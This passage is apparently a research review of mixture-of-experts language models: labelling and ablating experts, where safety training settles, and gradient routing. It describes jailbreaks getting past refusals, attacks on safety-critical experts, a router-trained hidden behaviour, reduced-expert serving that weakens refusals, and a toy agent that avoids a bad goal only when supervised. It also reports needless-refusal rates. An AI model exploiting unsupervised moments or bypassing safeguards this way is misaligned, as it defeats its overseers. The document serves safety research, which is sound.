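After studying neurons, Herbst and colleagues studied whole experts. The router can select an expert that contributes almost nothing, so they measured each expert's contribution as gᵢ(x)‖Eᵢ(x)‖, the length of its output vector multiplied by the router's weight. For each expert, they selected the 40 passages with the highest peak contribution from two million tokens of text, cut into short passages. A language model read 20 of these, along with the next tokens that the expert's output favoured, and wrote a one-sentence label. In a separate step, a language model judged which passages fitted the label from a set containing ten of the remaining 20 and ten from other experts.

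They did this for every expert in 14 layers of three models. Most labels had an F1 above 0.8, and those for Qwen3-30B-A3B often exceeded 0.9. The labels describe specific tasks. One expert in OLMoE's last layer closes brackets in LaTeX formulas, another completes the jargon of role-playing games, and a third works mostly on patents and legal documents. Herbst and colleagues conclude that experts specialize in narrow tasks rather than in broad subjects such as biology or particular sets of tokens.

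The paper supports this with a measure that doesn't depend on labels. It sorts the model's vocabulary into clusters of related tokens, from 10 broad clusters to 5,000 narrow ones, and measures how far an expert's mix of clusters differs from its layer's average, on a scale from 0 to 1. The bracket expert's output scored 0.05 with 10 clusters and 0.35 with 5,000. Part of that rise is automatic, since merging clusters can never make two mixtures look more different, and narrow clusters therefore nearly always give higher scores. The comparison with the expert's input is more convincing. Even with 5,000 clusters, the tokens it received scored only 0.07, so this expert receives almost any kind of token but produces a very specific kind of output.

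One expert's label failed because it was too narrow. The label was "Predicts achievement and overcoming verbs", plus a note on the verbs' position, because some of the expert's 20 passages involved words such as "defeat" and "prevail". But the expert also worked on ordinary verbs, including "pull" and "call". Every passage the label picked out was correct, but it missed nine in ten of the passages it should have picked out, for an F1 of 0.18.

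Herbst and colleagues tested whether experts do what their labels describe by generating 20 new sentences from the label of each of 30 OLMoE experts. Every sentence had a trigger word, where the expert should become active, and a target word that the expert should make more likely. In "the elephant in the room", the second "the" is the trigger and "room" is the target. In most cases, the expert that the sentence was written for was among the eight in its layer that contributed most to the target. The router left an expert out 80% of the time on sentences written for other experts.

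That 80% is less impressive than it sounds, because OLMoE selects 8 of 64 experts for each token, so the average expert is left out 87.5% of the time anyway. For the same reason, ranking in the top eight means little more than being selected by the router. The check does show that a label can predict when the router will choose an expert on new sentences, which is useful. It can't show that the model depends on the expert, because nobody switched one off.

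### Removing the experts

In *From Observation to Intervention*, Engmann, Adriano and Giese (2026) switched off experts at single token positions in three MoE models. In the early and middle layers they tested in OLMoE, removing the seven active experts with the highest router weights, which left only one, lowered the probability of the correct next token by about 8% or less on average. In the last layer, the same removal lowered it by about 35%.

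An expert can therefore have an accurate label and make almost no difference to the prediction. Engmann and colleagues also tested four statistics that developers use to decide which experts to delete, including how often the router selects an expert and how large its output is. None reliably predicted which active expert mattered more to a given prediction. The weight the router gave each expert for that token did so in only one of the 15 layers they tested, again the last layer of OLMoE.

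An expert may therefore be readable without containing everything the network can use to do the same task. If removing an expert barely worsens the model's predictions, something else in the network can compensate for the loss.

### What do experts specialise in?

Researchers disagree about whether experts specialise by subject. Reports on several open models, including OLMoE and DeepSeek-V3, describe different experts activating for different subjects. Mixtral's developers saw no obvious pattern by topic, and OpenMoE's developers found that its routing depended on the token and hardly at all on the context.

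In newer models, a token's context also affects which experts process it. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick (2026), in *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs*, gave OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b the word "apple" in everyday text and in code. The model sent the word to largely the same experts in the first layer and to increasingly different ones in later layers. They suspect that OpenMoE had too little training. *Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts* (2026) reports that the word "bank" shared only 14% of its experts between a phrase about a river and one about a central bank, at the first two stages of routing. These examples are single words, but they rule out a fixed assignment of tokens to experts. Grammar still matters a good deal. In *Path-Constrained Mixture-of-Experts* (2026), some routes through the layers mostly process punctuation, while others handle people's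 names or verbs such as "said".

In *The Illusion of Specialization*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) pose a more serious challenge to the idea that experts specialise. They sorted 57 exam subjects into nine domains, such as law and biomedicine, and listed the experts that the router favoured most in each. When they compared the lists for each pair of domains, on average 87% of the experts on either list were on both. In the layers they describe in detail, two to five experts ranked near the top in almost every domain and together received up to 70% of the router's weight. They call this group a "standing committee", and found that it often handles question words and common words such as "the" and "in". When they suppressed the committee in one layer of DeepSeek-V2-Lite, correct answers fell from 39% to between 3% and 12%, depending on the layer, and the model often gave no answer.

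That drop looks hard to reconcile with OLMoE's tolerance for losing seven experts out of eight. But the models and tests differ, and Engmann and colleagues removed experts at only one token position, so the intact network processed the rest of the text. Wang, Xu and colleagues also didn't compare the committee with randomly chosen experts, so it is unclear whether its members matter more than others.

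Their overlap figure also has a weakness, because by default they recorded the router's choices only at the last token of each question, and multiple-choice questions tend to end in much the same way. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick found that gpt-oss-20b used nearly identical experts in its deepest layers to read a difficult exam question and an encyclopedia passage about Wimbledon. Once it began to answer the question, it chose experts less like those it had used for the passage. Similar routing on two prompts is therefore poor evidence that the model will use the same experts for both answers.

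It is hard to interpret even which experts a model uses. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick took solutions that 60 models had written to 30 mathematics contest questions, ran them through three MoE models, and compared which experts were used most. For two models' solutions to the same question, the experts overlapped by about 60%, roughly the same as for one model's solutions to two different questions. The way a solution was written apparently mattered as much as its subject. They explain that the router applies a simple linear function to the network's internal state, so similar states must lead to similar experts, but different states can also lead to the same ones. Understanding experts would then be at least as hard as understanding those internal states, which nobody can do well for dense models either.

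### One expert, many unrelated jobs

*RouterInterp* (Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde, 2026) provides the strongest evidence against giving experts short labels. It argues that experts are in superposition, much as neurons are. There are far more topics than experts, so each expert must handle several, with less interference if those topics rarely occur together. One expert in the study responds to both C preprocessor commands and herbs and spices.

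To test this, Lasy and colleagues trained or borrowed sparse autoencoders, which are extra networks that break a model's activations into thousands of features, few of them active at once. For each expert, they took the 20 features that best predicted whether the router would select it. They then grouped the features' descriptions by meaning, which gave about 50 clusters across all the experts. An expert's 20 features fell into about 11 clusters on average, compared with about 17 for a random selection. Lasy and colleagues would expect a single cluster from an expert with one subject. That standard is too strict, since an expert that specialized in medicine could easily have features in several clusters, but 11 is still a lot.

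Lasy and colleagues also retested the labelling method of Herbst and colleagues, who had tested labels only on passages where the expert's contribution was near its peak. The retest used any passage in which the router selected the expert, mixed with a larger number in which it didn't. Labels made by the older method then had an average F1 of 0.38 on gpt-oss-20b and 0.31 on OLMoE, where always answering "yes" would score 0.26. In OLMoE, 19% of the labels were so narrow that they scored zero.

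Lasy and colleagues caution that these scores aren't directly comparable with the original ones, partly because their scorer was stricter about what counted as a match. But the difference in passages probably matters a great deal too, because a label may describe an expert's strongest activity well and still miss most of what the router sends it. The labels that Lasy and colleagues built from the autoencoder features scored higher, at 0.49 and 0.60. This makes reading experts directly somewhat less appealing, since it was supposed to make autoencoders unnecessary.

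Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, offer a way to reconcile most of these findings. In six models, they identified the 6.25% of neurons that contributed most to each kind of text, including mathematics, medicine and code. Two samples of the same kind of text shared 58% to 74% of these neurons, while samples of different kinds shared 15% to 24%. So neurons do specialise by subject, but the specialised neurons are scattered across experts that also do other work. For each subject, some experts still had more than their share of these neurons, and the router tended to favour those experts. Hu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What Gets Activated*, likewise found strong domain preferences in only a minority of experts.

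Zhou and colleagues found that, depending on the model, the experts that lean towards a subject make up 13% to 23% of the total and contain 66% to 83% of the neurons that are important for that subject alone. As a rough guide, an auditor examining a model's medical knowledge could start with perhaps a sixth of the experts. They would find plenty of unrelated material there, and would miss between a sixth and a third of the specifically medical neurons.

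### From brackets to goals

The 58 concepts in the probing study are all features of the text itself. A search pattern can find every example of each concept except the parts of speech, which is how Herbst and colleagues could collect thousands of labelled tokens. No search pattern can find the tokens at which a model is pursuing a goal or intends to deceive someone, and finding them would be the hardest part of an audit.

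A goal may also not match any one expert well, just as a bias in a model's advice might not match any one cluster. The router selects experts separately for each token in every layer, and a goal might depend on which experts are used together. OLMoE uses 8 of 64 experts at a time in each layer, which allows about 4.4 billion combinations that labels for the individual experts don't describe.

The labels are especially likely to miss rare behaviour. Suppose a model writes insecure code whenever a certain phrase appears, and the phrase occurs once in a hundred million tokens. The labelling method samples two million tokens and bases each label on 20 passages, so the sample will almost certainly not contain the phrase. The method would label the expert most responsible for the insecure code by its everyday work, perhaps "closes brackets in code", and that label could still get a perfect score.

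An auditor can still use an expert's label to decide where to begin, because it indicates the kind of text on which the expert contributes most. Anyone running the model can also record the router's choices with almost no extra work. This probably puts the auditor's ratio somewhat above 1 for questions about formats or subjects, but there is no evidence yet that it changes the ratio for questions about goals.

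A harmless-sounding label is not enough to clear an expert. An auditor would also have to look at passages where the expert is only weakly active, switch the expert off to see what changes, and find out what else in the network does the same job. Herbst and colleagues recommend treating labels as tentative summaries and testing them by removing experts and trying unusual inputs. They also warn that attackers could use the same methods to find components worth bypassing.

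## Mixture-of-experts models: where safety training settles

An auditor who can read some of a model's experts will want to know which of them make it refuse harmful requests. This depends partly on how the developer trained it to refuse. Safety training can change how an expert responds or which expert the router picks. *Routing-Aware Safety Alignment for Mixture-of-Experts Models* (Liang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that ordinary safety training relies heavily on the router, and that this leaves models less safe than they appear.

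### A shortcut through the router

Suppose expert A tends to refuse a certain kind of request, expert B tends to comply, and the router usually picks B. Safety training can reduce the model's error by teaching B to refuse, or by shifting the router towards A and leaving B unchanged. In the second case, the model refuses requests like those in its training data, but an unusually worded request may still reach B.

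Liang and colleagues call this an alignment shortcut. They looked for it in OLMoE, which has 16 layers with 64 experts each. They fine-tuned all its parameters to refuse jailbreaks, which are harmful requests reworded to get past a model's refusals. Then they made the fine-tuned model process each jailbreak with the experts the original model had used. If training had mainly changed the experts, restoring the original choice of experts should have made little difference.

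Fine-tuning raised the share of harmless answers from between 10% and 47%, depending on the kind of jailbreak, to 99% or 100% for all three kinds. With the old routes, the share fell to between 54% and 61%, so about half to three quarters of the improvement disappeared. The rest survived, which means that the experts had changed too. Mixtral lost about 40 percentage points in the same test.

However, the fully fine-tuned OLMoE refused too much to be released. The paper's figures imply that, after training against one of the jailbreaks, it refused every harmless question in a test of needless refusals. It also scored about zero on MMLU, where guessing would earn 25%, presumably because it refused the exam questions too. Developers normally mix ordinary requests into safety training, and the shortcut may be weaker when they do. The rerouting was also modest, since the fine-tuned model used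 the experts that jailbreaks favour only 15% to 18% less than before.

The outcome that Liang and colleagues regard as a failure can also be a deliberate design. In *Dialectics of Alignment* (2026), the experts hold harmful knowledge and the model relies on the router for safety. Without the router, the experts' average safety score is 2.8%. This design could work for a hosted model, but anyone who downloads the model controls the router.

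### Repairing the experts

Liang and colleagues propose a method called RASA, which trains the experts and the router in separate steps. It starts from pairs of prompts that make the same harmful request, once plainly and once as a jailbreak. A pair counts only if the model refuses the plain version and answers the jailbreak. Each expert then gets a score:

Δ = P(active | jailbreaks that got through) − P(active | the same requests, refused)

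An expert that is active 22% of the time on the jailbreaks and 10% on the refused versions scores 0.12. An expert that is active 60% on both scores zero, however much the model depends on it. Liang and colleagues call the highest-scoring experts "safety-critical". The term is confusing because other researchers use it for the experts that produce refusals, whereas the router uses these experts more when a jailbreak succeeds.

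RASA then alternates between two steps:

1. It freezes the router and trains only the selected experts to refuse the jailbreaks. Another language model words the refusals in many ways, so that the experts don't just memorise a phrase.
2. It freezes the experts and trains the router to send jailbreaks along the same routes as the refused versions. The training objective is KL(p_refused ‖ p_jailbreak), averaged over the layers. Here each p is the router's average distribution over the experts in a layer, and KL is a measure of difference that is zero when the two distributions match.

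The second step trains the router because the first, which changes the experts, always misses some, and new jailbreaks might reach those. Changing the experts can also shift harmless questions towards the ones that now refuse. But training the router does not work by itself. When Liang and colleagues tried it on OLMoE, the model gave harmless answers to just 18% of one kind of jailbreak and 8% of another. Routing a jailbreak like a refused request is evidently not enough to make the model refuse it.

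Selecting about 10% to 15% of the experts in each layer (6 to 10 of the 64 in OLMoE) worked best. Selecting fewer let more jailbreaks through, while selecting more reduced general ability and made the model refuse more harmless questions.

### How well the repair holds

The table shows results for OLMoE and Qwen3-30B-A3B after training against all three kinds of jailbreak. All figures are percentages. GSM8K is a test of school mathematics.

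| Model | Harmless answers to jailbreaks | Harmless questions refused | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMoE, original | 10 to 47 | 17 | 38 | 62 |
| OLMoE, repaired | 98 to 100 | 24 | 42 | 71 |
| Qwen3, original | 4 to 9 | 5 | 74 | 94 |
| Qwen3, repaired | 100 | 24 | 81 | 92 |

Mixtral, the third model, reached at least 97% with about 19% needless refusals. Its MMLU and GSM8K scores changed by no more than two points.

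The repaired Qwen3 refuses almost five times as many harmless questions as the original, which is a real drawback for its users. The rise in some general scores is odd, because RASA includes no general training data, and Liang and colleagues don't claim that the models became more capable. If a score can rise by seven points for no known reason, these tests could also miss a loss of similar size.

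The repair also worked on harmful requests from a different collection, where OLMoE gave harmless answers 87% to 99% of the time. It worked less reliably on other kinds of jailbreak. After training only against persuasive rewording, Qwen3 gave harmless answers to the other two kinds 0% and 6% of the time. The near-perfect scores therefore apply mainly to jailbreaks that the developer already has examples of. An attack designed to avoid the repaired experts succeeded 12% of the time, versus 60% against the fully fine-tuned model. But when several AI agents planned and adapted an attack over a conversation, even a version of RASA made for conversations gave harmless answers only 45% to 55% of the time.

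### Did the repair find where safety lives?

Liang and colleagues tested whether the selected experts were necessary by restoring those experts' original parameters in the repaired OLMoE. The share of harmless answers fell from 100% to 31%, but only to 92% when they restored the same number of randomly chosen experts instead. They tested whether the selected experts were sufficient by putting the repaired versions into the original model, which raised the share of harmless answers from 10% to 74%.

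These tests show where RASA put the new refusals. That result was almost guaranteed, because RASA trains only the selected experts and the router, so many of the randomly chosen experts had never changed. The tests don't show that the original model's refusals depended on the same experts.

Another of their experiments suggests that almost any of the experts can be trained to refuse. When they trained randomly chosen experts, OLMoE refused the targeted jailbreaks just as reliably. But needless refusals rose by 22 to 72 percentage points across the two models, and scores on a test of truthfulness fell by up to 31 points. The score Δ therefore seems to identify experts that can learn to refuse with little damage to anything else, which is useful to a developer but doesn't help an auditor locate the existing safeguard.

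The repair is also less selective than "10% to 15% per layer" suggests, because RASA chooses experts afresh for each batch of training data. Over a whole run on OLMoE, it selected between 234 and 265 of the 1,024 experts, and 86% to 96% of those were in the first four layers. Those layers have only 256 experts, so RASA retrained at least three quarters of the experts there.

Even so, restoring about an eighth of the experts undid most of the repair, so a safeguard can depend on relatively few parts of a model. Attackers can also choose targets using the same measurement that developers use to decide which experts to repair. In *SEAL*, Meng, Hindriks and colleagues (2026) explicitly use an existing attack's measure to find the neurons it would target, then protect those neurons.

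Finding the experts to repair took about 20 minutes on one high-end chip for OLMoE and an hour and a half for Qwen3, so computing time will stop neither auditors nor attackers. Access matters more, because only the developer can take such measurements on a hosted model, while anyone can take them on a model whose weights are published.

### Holding the routes steady

Routing can also change after safety training. *Defending MoE LLMs against Harmful Fine-Tuning via Safety Routing Alignment* (Kim, Song and colleagues, 2025) measured how far a model's routing of harmful requests moved during further fine-tuning. In three models, the routing moved further as fine-tuning went on, and the models gave more harmful answers. Both happened even when the fine-tuning data was harmless.

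Routing changes and harmful answers could both increase during fine-tuning without one causing the other, so Kim and colleagues also intervened on the routing. At intervals during fine-tuning, they penalised differences between the model's current routing and its original routing on 100 harmful requests. After OLMoE had trained on 5,000 ordinary examples and 500 harmful ones, it gave harmful answers 62% of the time without the penalty and 5% with it. With the best of four defences designed for dense models, the rate was 13%. The penalty reduced harmful answers in all eight models they tested, including gpt-oss-20b (84% to 7%) and Llama 4 Scout (79% to 3%), and added about 2% to OLMoE's training time.

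This is good evidence that drift in routing contributes to the harm, but it doesn't show that the safeguard depends on routing alone. The router's choice depends on the network's internal state, so penalizing routing drift also discourages changes to that state, which may protect refusals in other ways.

The modular structure helps a company defend a hosted model that customers can fine-tune, because it gives the company something easy to monitor and hold in place. It offers no protection against someone who downloads the model, because they can leave the penalty out.

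Meng and colleagues' method, SEAL, tries to avoid dependence on the router. Many recent models have shared experts, which process every token whatever the router chooses. SEAL gives safety training only to these experts, and the number of parameters it trains is at most 0.25% of the model's total. It cut the share of harmful requests that DeepSeekMoE-16B answered from 61.3% to 8.5%. On Qwen1.5-MoE, a variant of SEAL cut the share from 27.5% to 13.1%. A RASA-style method that trained a similar number of parameters in routed experts cut it only to 22.2%. Training shared and routed experts together cut it the most, to 8.2%.

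SEAL helped less against jailbreaks, lowering their success rate from 66.4% to 56.5% on Qwen1.5-MoE. On Qwen3.5, whose shared experts are very small, the version with SEAL answered 13.2% of harmful requests after an attacker had disabled parts of its routed experts, compared with 5.9% for the version without SEAL. Meng and colleagues suspect that most of this model's safety lies in its routed experts, and that training the shared ones disturbed it.

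### Do safety experts exist?

Several groups have reported that a model's refusals depend on a few experts, and that the model stays about as accurate when those experts are disabled. Others conclude that no such experts exist. According to *GateBreaker* (2025), safety comes jointly from the experts that the model uses most for all kinds of text.

Measurements of routing mostly support the second view. *Safety-Oriented Routing Analysis of Mixtral MoE Under Benign and Harmful Prompts* (Siddiky, 2026) found that it took 174 of Mixtral's 256 experts to account for 80% of the router's choices on harmful prompts, and 176 on harmless ones. That study used only ten prompts of each kind, but a larger study had similar results. *Frequency Is Not Sensitivity* (Siddiky, Zhu and Dong, 2026) compared 500 harmful and 500 harmless prompts in five models, and found that four to seven of the ten most-used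 experts were the same for both. It also found that how often harmful prompts use an expert is a poor guide to how much refusals depend on it.

That finding seems to count against Δ, which is a difference in frequency. However, Liang and colleagues compared Δ with a slower method that estimates each expert's influence from gradients. The two methods chose mostly the same experts, and repairing either set worked about equally well. Both results can be true if experts that can learn to refuse are much easier to find than those that already make the model refuse, as the success of randomly chosen experts suggests.

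The definition of Δ may also explain part of the disagreement. If refusals depend on experts that are active on all kinds of input, as *GateBreaker* concludes, those experts will be about equally active on jailbreaks and refused requests. Their Δ scores will then be near zero, and RASA will not select them.

Researchers also disagree about which layers matter. RASA mostly selects experts in OLMoE's first four layers, while Kim and colleagues found the most drift in its upper layers and got the best protection by holding those steady. Some of the safeguard may lie outside the experts. In *Decomposing Refusal Steering in Mixture-of-Experts Models*, Marbut, Wheeler and Olson (2026) found that single experts carry a substantial part of the refusal signal, but not all of it. Their results are consistent with a role for the attention layers, though they did not test this directly.

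The evidence fits a safeguard that is spread unevenly through the model and depends on some parts more than others, including some it can't work without. An attacker can then break it by targeting a few experts, even if those experts don't fully explain how it works. The same can be true of a single neuron in a dense model. An auditor who found a few experts that mattered for safety would still have to examine the frequently used general-purpose experts, the attention layers and the router.

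The router is easy to overlook because it is small. In *Routing-Mediated Structural Pseudo-Alignment in Sparse Mixture-of-Experts*, training only the router gave OLMoE a hidden behaviour while the model kept its ordinary accuracy. An auditor who checked every expert in that model would have found no changes.

### Compared with dense models

Mixture-of-experts models show little sign of having weaker safeguards overall than comparable dense models. *MoE-RBench* (2024) found that the two kinds of model responded about equally safely to harmful questions, and that mixtures of experts did slightly better on adversarial inputs, by 2.4% on average. The models it tested are now old. *Emergent Misalignment in Mixture-of-Experts Models* studied how fine-tuning a model on a narrow fault, such as insecure code, makes it misbehave much more broadly. The effect was weaker in models with sparser routing,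 but the comparison used three models from different companies, which differ in much more than their routing.

Fine-tuning is an easy way to remove refusals from both kinds of model. In tests by Meng and colleagues, undefended models answered 53% to 94% of harmful requests after fine-tuning on 300 harmful examples, and models with SEAL answered 47% to 87%. Someone who can fine-tune a downloaded model gains little from knowing which experts its refusals depend on, so for refusals the attacker's ratio probably matters no more in mixture-of-experts models than in dense ones. Experts may be more useful for storing hazardous knowledge so that a developer can remove it, as *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) proposes.

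The safeguards do depend on which experts run, a weakness that dense models lack. This can cause trouble even with no attacker inside the system. Companies that host these models sometimes run fewer experts per token to save time, and they usually check only that accuracy holds up. *SafeStart* (Potraghloo, Shokoufa and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models with about two thirds of their usual experts. Qwen1.5-MoE answered 65.0% of harmful requests that came with an instruction not to refuse, up from 46.6% with all its usual experts. The share also rose significantly in OLMoE and DeepSeek-V2-Lite, by 9.5 and 6.6 percentage points. In all three, the MMLU score fell by less than two points. Two other models became safer.

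Most of the damage occurred while the model was reading the prompt and writing its first few tokens. Refusals in dense models also depend mainly on the first few tokens. Potraghloo and colleagues found that running all the usual experts up to the eighth token of the answer, and fewer after that, prevented nearly all of the damage. This kept at least 85% of the speed gain when the system was answering 8 or 32 requests at once. An auditor's findings about refusals therefore hold only for the number of experts running during the audit, and the operator should test refusals again before changing that number.

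## Gradient routing: deciding in training where knowledge and tendencies are stored

In a mixture of experts, each expert's role emerges during training, and researchers have to work out that role afterwards. With gradient routing, the developer sets aside part of the network in advance for some subject or behaviour, then trains the network so that examples of it change only that part. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler et al., 2024) introduced the method and applied it to both knowledge and behaviour.

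### Masking the backward pass

A network processes each training example in two passes. On the forward pass, the data runs through the layers and produces a prediction. On the backward pass, the algorithm works back from the error and calculates the gradient for every weight. Gradient routing changes only the backward pass, where it multiplies gradients by a mask, a set of numbers that the developer chooses for each kind of example.

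In ordinary training, the gradient at a unit v is a sum of contributions from all the units u that v feeds into. Cloud and colleagues add one factor, α:

gradient at v = Σ αᵥᵤ × (gradient at u) × (∂u/∂v), summed over the units u

If every α is 1, this is ordinary training. If α is 0, nothing flows back along that connection, and the weights behind it don't learn from the example that way. A negative α makes them learn in reverse. In PyTorch, a common programming library for neural networks, the method takes two lines per layer:

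```
act = layer(x)
x = mask * act + (1 - mask) * act.detach()
```

The `detach` command keeps a value but stops gradients from flowing back through it. If a neuron's activation is 5 and its mask is 0.25, the second line computes 1.25 + 3.75 = 5. The prediction stays the same, but only a quarter of the gradient gets through.

The first test used handwritten digits. An autoencoder compresses an image into a short code, here 32 numbers, and rebuilds the image from it. Cloud and colleagues routed the digits 0 to 4 to one half of the code and 5 to 9 to the other. To check what information the second half held, they then trained a new decoder on that half alone. The decoder rebuilt the high digits with an average error of 0.08 and the low digits with an average error of 0.32, drawing nearly the same image for every low digit.

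One comparison matters to auditors because it shows that leaving data out of training may not keep the information out of a network. After an ordinary autoencoder was trained only on the digits 5 to 9, a new decoder could still rebuild 0 to 4 from its encoding with an error of 0.08. The network had never seen a low digit, but the strokes it had learned from the high ones were good enough to rebuild them. Keeping the information out required a penalty on large values in the encoding, and with such a penalty, leaving out the low digits did nearly as well as routing them (0.27).

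### Expand, Route, Ablate

For language models, Cloud and colleagues use a procedure with three steps:

1. *Expand.* Add new neurons to some of the layers. A 28-million-parameter model got 64 extra neurons in each of its first five layers.
2. *Route.* Train the model from scratch on all the data. On words that belong to the unwanted subject, the new neurons learn normally, while the original neurons in those layers learn less, not at all, or in reverse.
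3. *Ablate.* Delete the new neurons, then train very briefly on harmless text to repair the damage.

One test used simple children's stories, with trees as the unwanted subject. About a fifth of the stories contained a word such as "tree" or "forest". For the word "tree", the original neurons had a mask of −0.75, so training pushed them towards predicting it worse. The word "bird", which often appears in stories about trees, had a milder mask, and "the" had none.

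Cloud and colleagues mainly wanted to know what happens when the labels are incomplete, so they hid the labels on some of the tree stories and treated those stories as ordinary ones. Data filtering then leaves these stories in the training data, and the model learns about trees from them. Whenever any labels were missing, Expand-Route-Ablate removed more of the model's knowledge of trees than filtering did, both before and after retraining on 64 tree stories. With complete labels, filtering was the most resistant to retraining, which undid most of RMU's effect.

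The routed model also got worse at everything else, and routing more data made it worse still. Asked to continue a story about a kind girl named Lily, it wrote that "she saw a sad boy sitting bald man sitting heart empty". Some of the forgetting may therefore have been general damage, and Cloud and colleagues had to correct for such damage when they compared their method with RMU at full labelling.

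### Absorption

It is odd that routing beats filtering at all when both use the same incomplete labels. Cloud and colleagues explain it by absorption, the tendency of a network to learn related but unlabelled data in the part already assigned to that subject. Their argument goes as follows:

1. Labelled examples build features in the assigned part that are useful for the whole subject, not just for those examples.
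2. The assigned part runs on every input, so these features also help to predict the unlabelled examples.
3. The error on the unlabelled examples is therefore already small, and the rest of the network has little reason to learn the same features.

The third step follows from how the gradient works. In standard training, the push to raise the score of the correct word equals one minus the probability the model already gives it. In a made-up example, a model gives the word "branch" a probability of 5% without the tree neurons and 80% with them. The tree neurons therefore reduce the push on the rest of the network from 0.95 to 0.20, which is why absorption should be strong but never complete.

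It also requires the assigned part to be active during the prediction. Cloud and colleagues compared their method with DEMix, an older design that has a separate expert for each labelled kind of text and runs only one expert at a time in each layer. The tree expert never ran on unlabelled tree stories, so the other expert learned about trees from them. Unless every label was present, deleting the tree expert left the model slightly better at tree stories. So an architecture with separate parts can still store the same knowledge in two of them.

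In another experiment, Cloud and colleagues routed a single token, "California", to one of the numbers that a 303-million-parameter model passes from layer to layer. After training, that number was also closely linked to "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento", though they had not routed any of these. When they added a constant to the number as the model wrote, four of the five samples they published mentioned California.

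But the 300 tokens most closely linked to that number also include "Japan", "almonds" and "Harvard". Developers label a part of a routed network by what they sent there, but absorption can bring in other material, which an auditor has to inspect the part to identify.

### Virology in a larger model

Cloud and colleagues then trained a model with 0.7 billion parameters on about 13 billion tokens of educational web text, plus roughly half of a set of biology papers that accompanies WMDP. They routed just 20 tokens, including "virus", "DNA" and "vaccine", to 80 neurons in each of the first eight layers.

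Deleting those neurons raised the loss (the model's prediction error) by 1.69 on the biology papers and by 1.94 on general text, so at first it hurt general text more. The researchers repaired the model with 32 training steps on general text, then tried to restore the virology with 20 steps on two of the papers. Afterward, the loss was still 0.182 higher than before the deletion on the biology papers, but only 0.032 higher on general text. The model typically gave the correct next token about 17% less probability than before on the papers and 3% less on general text. Leaving the 20 routed tokens out of the calculation only lowered the increase on the papers from 0.182 to 0.171, so the model had lost more than its ability to predict those tokens.

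This is decent evidence that the routing worked, but weak evidence that the removal would last. The repair used about four million tokens of varied general text, while the attack trained repeatedly on only two papers, and a real attacker would use more. Cloud and colleagues also didn't test any other method at this size, so the experiment doesn't show whether RMU or filtering would have done better.

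### Two destinations on a small grid

The paper's smallest experiment is the most relevant to alignment, because it localises a tendency. A diamond and a ghost are placed at random on different squares of a five-by-five grid. An agent, here a small neural network, moves one square at a time until it reaches either of them or has taken 32 steps. Its trainer wants it to go to the diamond and not to the ghost.

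The trainer can't always see which square the agent reached. At the start of each episode, each of the two squares is independently supervised with probability p. If the agent ends on a supervised square, the trainer learns which kind it was. Otherwise the trainer learns only that the agent reached one of the two. The agent's input includes which squares are supervised, so it can behave well when the trainer can check and differently otherwise.

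No reward can solve this problem, because a reward can depend only on what the trainer observes. The agent must therefore earn exactly as much for reaching an unsupervised ghost as for reaching an unsupervised diamond. Cloud and colleagues tried the obvious scheme of subtracting a point for a supervised ghost and adding a point for any other arrival. The agent learned to avoid supervised ghosts but walk to an unsupervised ghost whenever it was closer than the diamond, so an auditor who tested the agent only under supervision would have approved it.

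The routed agent gets a point for reaching either square, so nothing in its reward discourages ghosts. Instead, the network has two experts and a gate that mixes their outputs:

output = Γ × (diamond expert) + (1 − Γ) × (ghost expert)

The gate's value Γ lies between 0 and 1 and depends on the grid. If the agent ends on a supervised diamond, the diamond expert learns from the episode but the ghost expert does not, and the gate learns to favour the diamond expert. If the agent ends on a supervised ghost, the roles are reversed. After any other episode, the whole network learns as usual. After training, the researchers fix Γ at 1, which switches the ghost expert off.

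The formula also suggests why a few labels can have a large effect. Each expert's share of the gradient is proportional to its weight in the mixture. If Γ is 0.9 in an unlabelled episode, the diamond expert's output gets nine times as much of the gradient as the ghost expert's. Once the labelled episodes have taught the gate which expert goes with which destination, each unlabelled episode mostly trains the expert that already handles its destination, which is a form of absorption. Cloud and colleagues found that they needed both the learned gate and the routing. With the gate fixed at 0.5, the experts began to specialise but on average lost their specialisation again, and with a gate but no routing they never specialised reliably.

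At 1% supervision, neither square is supervised in about 98% of episodes. The diamond expert still did better than both methods a real trainer could have used, the naive reward and data filtering. At 5% supervision, it performed about as well as they did with six times as much. Filtering, which trains only on episodes with a known outcome, failed to learn the best routes at any supervision level below 40%, however long it trained.

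Cloud and colleagues also trained an idealised agent that could learn from both supervised and unsupervised endings, with the number of episodes cut to match. At 10% supervision, this agent needed three to four times as much training to catch up with the routed one, but it finished about 0.2 ahead on a scale where a diamond is worth up to 1 and a ghost down to −1. The routed agent lost those points because it walks onto a ghost on its shortest path to the diamond.

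### Can an auditor read the goal, or only switch it?

In the experiment, an auditor would know where each tendency is stored, which no method so far could reliably establish for a dense model or a mixture of experts. The auditor still wouldn't know how to interpret a tendency from the weights. Cloud and colleagues didn't examine the experts' weights to see how they determine the agent's path. The names "diamond expert" and "ghost expert" come from the training procedure, and the evidence for them is that the agent goes to the diamond when the ghost expert is off.

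The agent's habit of stepping on ghosts shows how a name like "diamond expert" can mislead. This expert has learned to reach diamonds regardless of ghosts, so an auditor who took its name to mean that it also avoids ghosts would be mistaken. Researchers could discover this only by watching it on suitable grids.

The gate is easier to inspect than the experts because it outputs one number at each step. If Γ falls towards 0 on an unsupervised grid, the agent is probably heading for the ghost, and a monitor could stop the agent. Cloud and colleagues propose similar monitoring for larger systems, where a module's activity would show that the model is using a sensitive capability. Such a monitor works only if the behaviour can't also arise elsewhere in the network.

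Whoever controls the gate can choose either destination. Setting Γ to 0 instead of 1 makes the same network seek ghosts, without any training or search. In the terms used for other modular designs, the tendency is removable and seems fairly complete but is barely readable, the combination that helps an attacker most. On a hosted model, only the operator can reach the gate. A developer who publishes the weights would have to delete the ghost expert first to keep downloaders from switching to it. Even then, the agent can already walk and still receives the ghost's position as input, so retraining it to seek ghosts would need only a different reward. Nobody measured how long that takes, but it should be quick on a grid this small.

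### What has to work after the cut

Cloud and colleagues distinguish capabilities, such as finding the shortest path to the ghost, from dispositions, such as choosing to take it. They expect both to be hard to remove, for different reasons.

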